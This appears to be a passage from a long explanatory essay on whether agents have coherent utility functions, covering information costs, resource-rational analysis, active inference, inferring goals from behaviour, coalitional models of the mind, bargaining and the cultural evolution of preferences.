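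Radner responds to such limits by taking rules that people commonly follow and working out where they lead. One of his examples is a manager who always attends to whichever activity is doing worst, a practice known as putting out fires. Suppose she has two activities, each of which gains 3 points in an average week when she attends to it and loses 1 point when she doesn't. She will end up spending half her time on each, and both will gain an average of 1 point a week in the long run. Radner reports that in his model, putting out fires gives every activity some chance of surviving indefinitely if any way of dividing her time does. Other rules may give a better chance, but she can follow this one without knowing any of the growth rates.

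### Putting a price on information

A common mathematical model of limited thinking supposes that an agent has a default way of behaving and pays to depart from it. Let p0(a) be the probability that it takes action a by default, and p(a) the probability after it has thought about the choice. The agent chooses p to maximise

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β)KL(p‖p0),

where KL(p‖p0) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p0(a)). The KL term, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the agent keeps to its default and grows as p moves away from it. The number β measures how cheap thinking is, so 1/β is the price of one unit of divergence.

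At the best p, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This requires U(a) − (1/β) log(p(a)/p0(a)) to be the same for every action, and rearranging gives

p(a) ∝ p0(a) exp(βU(a)).

Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and by default picks either with equal probability. It will choose the better one with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), which is 73% when β = 1 and 99% when β = 5. At β = 1, always choosing the better action would be a mistake, because the penalty for thinking would be 0.69, leaving only 0.31. Choosing at random has no penalty and yields 0.5 on average. The 73% policy yields 0.73 on average, with a penalty of 0.11, leaving 0.62.

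Defaults can outweigh utilities. If the agent's habit is to take the worse action 90% of the time, it will choose the better one only 23% of the time at β = 1, but 94% of the time at β = 5. Multiplying every utility by five has the same effect as multiplying β by five, so the model predicts that agents make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. Supporters of the coherence argument predict this too. But in this model, an agent can have a stable utility function and still choose differently on two identical occasions.

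The formula measures how far an agent moves from its default, which doesn't always match how hard it has to think. Suppose you have 100 equally likely answers to choose from. The formula gives a value of log 100, or about 4.6 units, for picking the right one with certainty, whether the question is to add 181 and 457 or to factor 82,717. Most people find the factoring far harder. To explain the difference, we need a theory of the steps an agent takes to reach its answer.

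### Should we judge a shortcut by utility or by results?

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have tried to supply such a theory with resource-rational analysis. The researcher specifies a utility function, an environment, the mental operations available to the agent, and the time and effort each operation takes. She then works out which procedure gives the highest expected utility after counting that time and effort against it, compares this procedure with what people do, and revises her assumptions about the operations if the two don't match. The agent doesn't have to solve the regress because the researcher does the optimising.

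In anchoring, for example, people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. This may be a good use of limited time if people start from that number and adjust it step by step, stopping when the extra accuracy no longer justifies the time another step would take. If so, the bias should shrink when errors matter more and grow when people are in a hurry. These predictions help guard against the main danger of the method, which is that a researcher free to invent the time and effort that thinking takes can make any behaviour look optimal.

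The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses a different standard, ecological rationality, which is how well a rule suits the environment where it's used, according to a measure such as profit or accurate prediction. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, argue that a rule's value depends on the kind of problem the agent has. Under what they call risk, the agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, and satisficing will usually do worse than optimising. Under uncertainty, the agent can't list everything that might happen. Leonard Savage gave planning a picnic as an example and said that his version of expected utility theory shouldn't apply there. Agents also can't optimise in problems like chess, which has completely known rules but around 10^120 possible games.

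In such cases, a simple rule can do better than a complicated one. A forecasting method with many adjustable parts will fit past data closely, including some accidents that don't recur. A rule that uses only one or two facts ignores most of these accidents. Artinger and colleagues therefore recommend testing rules against each other on cases not used to design them.

The two approaches often support the same rule but differ on whether we need a utility function to explain it. For Lieder and Griffiths, the agent has goals and its rules are good ways to pursue them with limited resources. For Gigerenzer, a rule can succeed by some external measure even if the agent has no single scale on which to weigh its goals. One way to tell the approaches apart is to change the environment. If people switch to whichever rules now serve the same goals best, a stable utility function helps explain their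 behaviour. If they keep using the old rules long after they could have learned better ones, we would predict their behaviour more accurately by studying the rules.

### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes goals as a kind of prediction. An animal predicts that its body will be warm. When its senses report that it is cold, it can either change the prediction or keep it and make it true by finding somewhere warmer. The theory assumes that exact probabilities are usually too hard to compute, so the agent instead minimises free energy, a quantity that is easier to compute and is never less than the agent's surprise at what it observes.

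The surprise of an observation o is −log P(o), where P(o) is the probability that the agent's built-in predictions give it. Suppose P is 0.9 for warm and 0.1 for cold, so log P is about −0.1 for warm and −2.3 for cold. If lighting a fire makes warmth certain and doing nothing leaves an even chance of cold, the average of log P is −0.1 with the fire and −1.2 without it. An agent that minimises expected surprise will light the fire, just as an expected utility maximiser would if its utility function were log P. Conversely, given any utility function U over a finite set of outcomes, we can let P(o) be proportional to exp(U(o)), and log P will then equal U plus a constant.

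Some versions of the theory differ from expected utility maximisation. In some, the agent tries to make the distribution of its observations match P. It would then prefer a fire that works 90% of the time to one that always works, because the unreliable fire matches its prediction exactly. Most versions also favour actions that reduce uncertainty, even when the answer wouldn't affect any later choice. An expected utility maximiser would give something up for information only if it might change what it does, unless it valued knowledge for its own sake.

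A common objection to active inference is that an agent that dislikes surprise should sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. The usual answer is that animals also predict food, warmth and company, so a dark room would soon surprise them. This answers the objection, but it requires the agent to have two sets of probabilities. A freezing animal must predict from the evidence that it will probably stay cold if it does nothing, and must also keep a prediction that it will be warm, which it doesn't revise in response to that evidence. The first set functions much like beliefs and the second much like desires. If the evidence does affect the second set, an animal that has been cold for years may come to predict cold and stop trying to avoid it, so its goals won't be stable. Coalitional agency, Ngo's account of a mind as a coalition of subagents, borrows from active inference.

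### Telling goals from mistakes

Once we allow that agents make mistakes, it becomes much harder to infer their goals from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function, which says what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Suppose Ana always orders tea instead of coffee. Here are two explanations:

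1. She values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and picks the drink with the higher value.
2. She values tea at 0 and coffee at 1, and picks the drink with the lower value.

Watching Ana order a thousand more drinks won't show which explanation is right, because both predict tea every time. Nor will choosing the simpler explanation, although simplicity was a good reason to dismiss the utility function that Shah constructed for his twitching robot. The second explanation is as short as the first, because it only replaces "higher" with "lower". A third explanation is that Ana wants nothing and her planner just orders tea.

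Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for a whole person, the third kind of explanation is probably shorter than the true one. Any complete account has to include the person's behaviour, and the third kind adds almost nothing else. A realistic account must also say which actions were mistakes and how large they were. For instance, it must explain why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The paper's formal results assume a reasonable programming language in which to measure length.

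Which explanation is true doesn't matter if we only want to predict Ana's next order, but it matters a great deal if we want to buy her a drink she will enjoy.

To settle the question, we need assumptions that we can't get from Ana's behaviour. We could assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, as in the information-cost model with a positive β and an even default. This rules out a preference for coffee, but it also treats errors as random, so if someone makes the same mistake every day, we will count the mistake as one of their goals. We could instead assume a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimate its strength together with her preferences. Resource-rational analysis could suggest which biases to expect, but Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the analysis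 assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Looking inside the agent may help too. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter him and take his confident play as a sign that she will lose. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which part of her brain represented the cards, and that requires assumptions as well.

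Even an agent that makes no mistakes can be hard to predict. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system chooses optimally, that we can observe its utility, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in familiar conditions. In their example, it chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among ordinary patients, A works for 60% and B for 40%. The system then meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. It may believe that A now works for 80% of them and B for 20%, or that A works for 40% and B for 80%. Both beliefs fit everything it has seen and done, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose. Their theorem states exactly when past behaviour does rule out a choice. This condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were common in the original environment,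 but in this example only 40% of ordinary patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces.

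## The case that a mind is a coalition of parts

The accounts of limited thinking above mostly assume that an agent has one set of goals, and that it makes odd choices because working out how to achieve them is hard. But people often explain their own inconsistency as a conflict between parts of themselves. Ana, for example, says that part of her wants to finish her novel and part of her wants to go to bed. If this is literally true, more time to think may not make her choices consistent, because each part could know exactly what it wants and still disagree with the other.

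### Builders, wreckers and later selves

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a large number of simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. A child playing with blocks has a Builder that makes towers and a Wrecker that knocks them down. Both belong to a larger agent, Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep for control of the child. Minsky suggested that the longer Builder and Wrecker stay in conflict, the weaker Play becomes against its rivals. The child may then leave the blocks and ask for food, although he is no hungrier than before. Someone who fitted a utility function to his behaviour might conclude that his tastes had changed.

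The psychiatrist George Ainslie divided the person by time instead. He argued that people and animals discount a reward steeply over the first few days of delay and more gently after that. A simple formula with this property is

V = A/(1 + D),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay in days, and V is what the reward is worth now.

Suppose Ana can have $50 now or $100 in three days. The $50 is worth 50/1 = 50 to her and the $100 is worth 100/4 = 25, so she takes the $50. Ten days earlier, when the delays were ten and thirteen days, the $50 was worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the $100 was worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so she preferred the $100. Her preference reverses two days before the $50 is due, when both rewards are worth about 16.7.

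Impatience alone doesn't cause the reversal. If each day of delay took 20% off the value of any reward, the delayed $100 would be worth $51.20 today, slightly more than the immediate $50. Ten days earlier, the two rewards would have been worth about $5.50 and $5.40. Extra waiting multiplies both values by the same factor, so their order never changes.

Ana's choices all follow one formula, so they are predictable, but she has no stable utility function over dated rewards. On the 1st of the month she prefers $100 on the 14th to $50 on the 11th, but on the 11th she prefers the $50. The earlier Ana therefore has a reason to restrain the later one. In an experiment that Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons could peck a key for a small immediate meal or wait for a larger one. Most pecked the key on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added another key that the pigeons could peck earlier to stop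 the first key from appearing, and three of the ten pigeons consistently used it.

Ainslie thought that when people can't bind themselves like this, they bargain with their later selves. Suppose Ana will face the same choice every day for thirty days, and expects to repeat today's choice on the other days. By her formula, taking the $50 every time is worth about 200 to her now, while waiting every time is worth about 226. She should therefore wait, although she would take the $50 if today's choice were the only one. With fourteen days or fewer, taking the $50 would still be worth more.

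Each day's Ana would most like to take the $50 herself and have all the later ones wait. She holds back because she expects later Anas to treat her lapse as a sign that the rule has failed. This would explain why people trying to quit drinking often prefer a rule of no alcohol at all to one of drinking less, and why they look for exceptions, such as birthdays, that won't count as precedents. The discounting formula by itself doesn't predict either habit.

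### Adding up utilities

If a mind contains several agents with their own goals, we need some way to work out what it will do as a whole. The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard answer for societies in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling argument for adding up people's well-being, a step that Mill and Sidgwick took for granted.

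Suppose that every member of a group is an expected utility maximiser, that the group is one too, and that they all use the same probabilities. Suppose also that whenever every member likes option x at least as much as option y, so does the group. Then, in the summary that the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor gives in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, the group's utility function must have the form

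U = b + Σ a_i U_i,

where U_i is the utility function of member i, b is any number, and the weights a_i are never negative.

The theorem holds because the group must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. So the group's utility for a lottery depends only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin toss determines which of two lotteries is played, each member's expected utility is halfway between its expected utilities for the two lotteries, and so is the group's. The same averaging applies at any other odds, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. The weights can't be negative, because the group never goes against a unanimous preference. The theorem doesn't determine how large each weight should be.

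Richard Ngo thinks this leaves groups with too few options. In his example, Alice and Bob want to merge into one agent, and each has a utility equal to the number of cakes they get. Suppose there are ten cakes and Alice gets x of them. With weights a and b, the merged agent's utility is

ax + b(10 − x) = 10b + (a − b)x.

If Alice has the larger weight, giving her a cake instead of giving it to Bob always raises this number, so she gets all ten. The same is true for Bob if his weight is larger. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to every split. It might happen to choose five each, but it would give everything to Alice if offered one extra crumb for doing so.

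The merged agent could instead maximise the product of their utilities, x(10 − x). This is 0 if either gets everything, 24 for a split of six and four, and 25 for five each. The mathematician John Nash proposed this rule for bargaining problems in 1950, with each person's utility measured from what they would get if they failed to agree. If Alice would have two cakes without a deal and Bob would have none, the product is (x − 2)(10 − x), which is highest when Alice gets six. The rule also doesn't require comparing utilities between people. If we counted Alice's utility in half cakes, every product would double and the best split would stay the same.

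The example depends on Alice enjoying her tenth cake as much as her first. If each person's utility were the square root of the number of cakes they got, the equally weighted sum would be 4.47 if they got five each and 3.16 if one of them got all ten. Maximising the sum would then also produce an even split.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that an even split can also be wasteful. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten tokens, each worth $3 to Bob and $1 to Alice. With five each, Bob has $15 worth and Alice has $5 worth. If Bob takes all ten and pays Alice $10, he has $20 worth and she has $10, so both are better off. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, argues for multiplying utilities when people can't compensate each other at a fixed rate. When they can, he accepts that they should maximise the sum and then divide the gains.

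### Preferring a coin toss to either prize

Suppose now that the ten cakes come in a sealed box that Alice and Bob can't divide. Let A be the outcome where Alice gets the box, B the outcome where Bob gets it, and T a fair coin toss between them. It seems fair to prefer T to both A and B, but no expected utility maximiser can do so.

By completeness, the merged agent has either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Suppose A ≽ B. Independence lets us mix both sides equally with A, which gives ½A + ½A ≽ ½B + ½A. The left side is A and the right side is T, so A ≽ T, and the agent doesn't prefer the toss to A. If B ≽ A, the same step with B shows that it doesn't prefer the toss to B. The toss's utility is the average of the utilities of A and B, which can't be higher than both.

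Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom. He calls an agent geometrically rational if it picks the lottery with the highest geometric mean of its members' expected utilities. With two equally weighted members, this means maximising the product of their expected utilities. The toss gives Alice and Bob five cakes each on average, for a product of 25, while the product is 0 for both A and B. An ordinary expected utility maximiser is the special case with one member.

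He defends this with a story about a married couple. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and Bob's preference is the stronger. There is also an 80% chance of a job for Bob in California, which would please him far more than either city. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |

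If the job didn't exist, they would choose Boston. But they have to plan for the case where Bob doesn't get it. If they plan to fall back on Boston, Alice expects 1 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, for a product of 8.8. If they plan to fall back on Atlanta, Alice expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and Bob expects 8.2, for a product of about 11.5. So they plan on Atlanta. Mixing both cities with the same chance of California has reversed their preference, which violates independence.

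Garrabrant says the couple would refuse if a swindler offered to send them to Boston for a penny once the job fell through, even though they prefer Boston to Atlanta. Bob had a good chance of getting what he most wanted, and in return he agreed to give way if it didn't work out. This requires the couple to keep to the plan they would have made beforehand instead of choosing afresh when they hear the news. With the box of cakes, a couple who chose afresh might never stop tossing the coin, because once Alice won the box, the product would be 0 again and another toss would look better.

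One could defend independence by counting "Atlanta after Bob had his chance" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" as different outcomes. But as with the traveller who paid to go in a circle, the axiom then rules out choices only if we say in advance which differences count.

Other critics accept that the couple's plan may be fair but deny that it expresses a preference. They see it as a rule that two people have adopted because they want different things, and they argue that there is no third agent whose preferences break the axiom. Garrabrant asks why, in that case, we should say that Bob has preferences. He thinks a single person can reasonably treat his own competing wishes the way the couple treat each other.

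### How coalitional agency is supposed to work

Ngo (2024) builds on Garrabrant's idea in *Coalitional agency*, which starts from the tension between simplifying one's values and keeping them as they are. For example, a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven may learn that there are no souls. He could drop the goal or replace it with something close, such as avoiding torture while he is alive. To keep it unchanged, he would have to act on elaborate suppositions about a world he no longer believes in.

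Ngo assumes an agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. He also assumes the agent has a goal of making its other goals simpler and more consistent. The agent's values then change through bargaining between this goal and the others. Outside incentives affect each side's bargaining strength but don't determine the outcome. Ngo admits the first assumption is doubtful for simple subagents, though he finds it hard to describe human inner conflict without it.

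No court enforces a bargain between parts of a mind. Ngo suggests that an agent may still keep its past self's promises because, if it breaks them, it can't expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. Ainslie's Ana waits for her $100 for a similar reason. Ngo says he respects the wishes of his younger selves and compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against the benefits of central power.

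The next problem is that a weighted sum needs true utilities, and the subagents may gain by lying about theirs. Suppose the part of Ana that wants to write gains 4 from an evening's work, and the part that wants to rest loses 6. With equal weights, the total is −2, so she should rest. But if the writing part reports a gain of 10, the total becomes 4 and Ana writes. The resting part can then report a loss of 20, and before long the reports no longer reflect what either part wants.

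So Ngo looks for incentive-compatible procedures, where each participant does best by following the procedure honestly. His simplest example is letting one person cut a cake and the other choose. If Alice cuts it seven to three, Bob takes the seven, so she cuts it evenly. Neither needs to know the other's utilities. But if Alice knows that Bob loves icing, she can still gain an advantage by cutting a small piece with most of the icing, which Bob will choose, and keeping the larger one.

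Ngo expects subagents to bargain over procedures rather than directly over outcomes, because they can't foresee every choice they will face. A rule such as "you decide about food and I decide about work" covers situations that neither subagent has thought of. He proposes different procedures for beliefs, actions and values.

For beliefs, he suggests a prediction market. Imagine a contract that pays one unit of influence if it rains tomorrow. A subagent that thinks rain is 70% likely will buy at 0.4, because it expects to gain 0.3. Its buying pushes the price up, and we can read the final price as the whole agent's degree of belief. Subagents gain influence when they predict well and lose it when they predict badly. If contracts on rain and on no rain together cost 1.1, a subagent can sell both for a guaranteed profit of 0.1, which pushes the total back towards 1.

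A market works less well for actions than for predictions. A subagent can profit from predicting one small part of a plan, but to carry the plan out it needs control of every part. Ngo therefore proposes an auction, in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive whatever reward it brings. If a subagent expects a reward of 8 and wins by bidding 12, it expects to lose 4, so it has no reason to exaggerate the plan's value.

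Values are harder, because no later event shows which value was correct. Ngo suggests a vote by random ballot, where each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Under majority voting, every option can lose to some other option, which leaves no clear winner. Suppose two parts of Ana, with equal votes, are planning a holiday. One values the mountains at 10, a lake at 7 and a city at 0, and the other values the city at 10, the lake at 7 and the mountains at 0. If each votes for its favourite, each has an expected value of 5, but if they agree to vote for the lake, each gets 7. Random ballots encourage such compromises, but Ngo notes that a subagent can win larger concessions by starting from an extreme position.

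His central conjecture is that expected utility maximisers bargaining over how to make joint decisions would often arrive at something like this arrangement. If so, the prices in the coalition's market would give its beliefs, and the results of its votes would give its goals. He calls the work vague and tentative, and no one has proved the conjecture.

### When every member gains

Ngo and two co-authors have since proved some results about a simpler model. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution expresses what the agent wants as well as what it predicts, and the agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. When agents P_1, …, P_n form a group with distribution P, member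 i gains if

E_P[log P_i] > E_{P_i}[log P_i],

which means that its average utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

The paper compares two ways of combining distributions. Linear pooling takes their weighted average. Logarithmic pooling raises each distribution to the power of its weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the product so that the probabilities add to 1.

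Suppose two subagents are choosing between Thai food, pizza and sushi. Both give Thai 79%, but the first gives pizza 20% and sushi 1%, while the second gives pizza 1% and sushi 20%. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives Thai about 90% and the others about 5% each, because each subagent has nearly ruled out the other's second choice. This raises each subagent's average utility from −0.55 to −0.53. Linear pooling leaves Thai at 79% and gives pizza and sushi 10.5% each, which lowers both averages to −0.84.

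Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make some members better off without making another worse off. This is because no member's average utility under a linear pool can exceed the weighted average of what the members had on their own, so whoever started with the most can't gain. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every member, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, the pool's probabilities fall between those of the members. If one member gives Thai a 90% probability and another gives it 60%, any pool gives it less than 90%, so the first member is worse off.

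Even with more outcomes, for some groups, no choice of weights benefits every member. A member can also gain from joining while one of its own subagents loses. This matters for Ngo's picture of coalitions inside coalitions, because a deal that suits a political party may not suit one of its factions.

Another of the theorems shows that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of two different subagents, or of a thousand. So being able to describe a mind as a coalition is as uninformative as being able to describe any behaviour as maximising some utility function. To show that Ana contains a writer and a sleeper, we need evidence that the two parts respond separately to different things, such as deadlines and tiredness.

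The paper applies its model to personas in language models. It shows that if a developer gives more weight to a friendly persona while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, and doesn't reduce the weight of other personas that agree with it, the weight on some opposed persona must rise. In the paper, "personas" are components of a mathematical description and needn't correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model.

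### Agents made of agents

A general theory would also have to cover companies, states and bodies. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit describes what he would want from one. It should use the same kind of mathematical object at every level, so a theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail, because a contract isn't an agent. It should describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where the whole gains power at the expense of its parts. It should also represent beliefs and goals at each level, including goals about other levels, such as a company's aim to make its employees more loyal.

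Kulveit compares the study of minds as coalitions today with the study of strategy before game theory. Generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about conflict and cooperation, but few people expected one branch of mathematics to cover all of it. He hopes a similar theory could express what it means for a whole to treat its parts kindly. Some people suppress the parts of themselves they dislike, while he tries to find arrangements that all his desires can trust. He also thinks an AI system could develop parts concerned with helpfulness and harmlessness, and some reasoning models already produce text that resembles a debate.

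Kulveit decides whether a collection of agents is itself an agent by asking whether we predict its behaviour better when we treat it as one. An ant colony probably passes this test, and a crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalise the test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They ask whether a model with one agent correctly predicts what the group does when we intervene on its members.

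One of their examples is a learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict the reward from each action, and the actor picks actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. Neither part aims to maximise the reward itself, but the authors prove that we can model the pair as a single agent that does.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a simple utility function. They compared this model's errors with those of a baseline that assumed no change. When a country adopted the median of its citizens' choices, the single-agent model reduced the error by 88.6%. Under a more elaborate rule that makes voters pay for the costs they impose on others,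 it reduced the error by 95.0%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, its error was 9.3% larger than the baseline's, though some of that error was unavoidable because no model could know which citizen would be chosen. Random choice is close to the rule that Ngo proposes for values, and a mind that chose this way without first reaching compromises would be hard to predict as a single agent.

A reviewer of Kulveit's essay makes the same point with a smaller example, in which two players each act like a maximiser but the pair does not. Each player chooses heads, tails or a coin toss. If each thinks the other can anticipate a definite choice, tossing a coin can be the best option for each of them. But no utility function over the four possible results makes two coin tosses the uniquely best choice for the pair, because the average of four numbers can't exceed the largest.

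### Why not merge into one maximiser?

Critics of coalitional agency doubt that a coalition would last, because its subagents could pick a leader at random and let it run everything. The result would be an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Ngo replies that choosing a leader this way is wasteful. In the holiday example, a random leader gives each part of Ana an average of 5, while the lake gives each part 7. He adds that countries sometimes fall into dictatorship, but that they tend to fall behind countries that don't.

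This answers the proposal to choose a leader at random, but not a merger on better terms. An agent that maximised the sum of the two utilities would also choose the lake, which has a total of 14, compared with 10 for the mountains or the city. More generally, if the subagents know all their options, can randomise between them and can make binding deals, then any deal they can't all improve on maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. (Some researchers make a related argument about committees whose members hold vetoes.) Ngo replies that subagents rarely know all their options, can't check what the others really want, and have a reason to break the deal once they find they will get nothing from it. I think this is his best argument, and it makes coalitional agency a theory about bounded agents. It gives much less reason to expect a coalition when the parts can inspect each other and make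 reliable commitments.

The Portuguese man o' war looks like a single jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms that can't survive apart. Some form its float, while others sting prey, digest food or reproduce. One critic expects a similar merger in any highly optimised mind, with its subagents ending up as components that serve a single purpose. He also notes that simple chess programs play well with a fixed way of scoring positions and a search procedure, without anything resembling a subagent.

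Ngo accepts that coalitions and maximisers would behave alike if they could plan well enough. A strong chess program can ignore every rule of thumb because it has calculated the consequences of its moves. But he thinks even an agent far more intelligent than humans couldn't plan that precisely in the wider world. An agent with this limit benefits from having a part that can object to a clever plan because such plans usually fail, even when that part can't find the mistake.

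Critics also complain that the theory has little mathematics, and Ngo agrees. The theorems of Lee and colleagues only partly answer this complaint. They take each member's distribution and weight as given, so they don't cover lying, which was Ngo's main reason for replacing weighted sums with markets and votes. Jørgensen and colleagues do let their simulated citizens vote strategically, but they chose the voting rules themselves, so their results don't show which rules subagents would agree on.

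One critic objects to looking for a single theory that covers every level, arguing that we learn more about an agent's unity and foresight from the level and speed of selection than from any general theory of bargaining. Ants in a colony cooperate because natural selection acts largely on whole colonies, so the ants survive or die out together. A company can plan ten years ahead if no competitor could bankrupt it sooner. Selection would also explain why a kidney, which can't reproduce without the rest of the body, seems less like an independent agent than a single cell does. A defender of coalitional agency can reply that selection helps to determine which parts have bargaining power and which deals last. The critic also concedes that selection alone doesn't explain how millions of people can build a country and start a space programme.

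## The case that values come from culture

Ngo's subagents already have goals when they start bargaining, and Simon's house seller already knows that she wants money. Neither account explains where those goals came from. Researchers who study cultural evolution think that people learn many of their goals from one another, much as they learn a language. If so, someone's utility function depends partly on whom she has learned from, and it may change when she spends time with different people.

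### Recipes that nobody worked out

Cultural evolution is change in beliefs, skills and norms as people copy some variants more than others. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed much of the mathematical theory in the 1980s, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich has since done a lot to test and popularise it. In this theory, people do things differently because they experiment and make copying mistakes. Learners then copy some people more than others, such as those who seem healthy, successful or respected. Since each generation starts from what the last one knew, small improvements can add up to techniques that no individual could have invented.

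Henrich's best-known example, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent the immediate symptoms, so a cook who experimented might well decide the other steps were a waste of time. The remaining cyanide causes harm over years, and she would be unlikely to trace that harm to her cooking. Portuguese traders took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and Henrich reports that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in Africa.

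A slight bias in copying is enough to spread such a method. Suppose 1% of cooks use it. Each new cook watches two older women chosen at random, and when their methods differ, she copies the safer one 60% of the time, because that woman's family looks a little healthier. If p is the share of cooks who use the safe method, the share in the next generation is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2p(1 − p).

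After about 25 generations, half the cooks use it, and none of them needs to have heard of cyanide.

An expected utility maximiser might follow the recipe too, if experience had taught her that her elders usually know best. The example also concerns means rather than ends, since everyone involved wants to eat without getting ill. To show that culture also supplies ends, we need people who understand the consequences of their options and still choose differently.

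### One game in fifteen societies

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets their share; if not, neither gets anything. When university students play, the average offer is 40% to 45% of the sum, the most common offer is half, and responders reject offers of 20% about half the time. If all players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, responders would accept any offer above zero and proposers would offer as little as possible.

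In 1996 Henrich found much lower offers among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon. To learn whether this was a fluke, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, compared fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In all, 564 pairs played the game once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Mean offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to well over half:

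| Society | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (offers made up by the researcher) |

People often played much as they behaved in everyday life. The people of Lamalera hunt whales in large crews and divide each catch by strict rules. Hadza hunters share meat, but sometimes wait outside camp until dark to sneak some home. The Gnau and their neighbours, the Au, rejected offers of more than half about as often as low ones. In their villages, accepting a large gift puts you in debt to the giver, who can call in the debt when it suits him.

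The researchers ranked the societies on how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperation outside the family, and on a combined measure of market exchange, settlement size and political complexity, which they called market integration. Write C for the first score and M for the second. The equation that best fits the data is

mean offer = 0.261 + 0.021C + 0.012M.

The Machiguenga score 1 and 4.5, so the equation predicts an offer of 34%, but they offered 26%. Lamalera scores 7 and 9, so the equation predicts 52%, and its people offered 57%. Together, the two scores account for 47% of the variation among the societies' mean offers.

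This doesn't show that markets make people fair. The fieldworkers produced most of the rankings by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order. Henrich and colleagues also say they can't tell which way the causation runs. If trading taught people to make fair offers, those who traded or worked for wages should have offered more than their neighbours, but in most of the societies with suitable data they didn't. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, a person's village helped predict their offer, but the village's distance from the nearest market town didn't.

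### Most of the variation is within countries

In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed a much broader sample of 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together contain about 90% of the world's population. Their Global Preference Survey measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and willingness to return favours and to punish unfairness. To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose between a payment today and a larger one in a year, then raised or lowered the later payment depending on the answer. Five of these questions placed each person at one of 32 levels of patience. The choices were hypothetical, but the researchers had selected questions whose answers predicted what people did in experiments with real money.

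Countries' averages differed clearly, but differences between countries accounted for only about 10% of the variation among individuals. This share ranged from 7% for willingness to punish unfairness to 13.5% for patience. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because people don't answer the same question the same way every time. If half the variation in answers were noise, the between-country share of the real variation would be twice as large, about 20%. Falk and colleagues are confident that the true share is below 50%.

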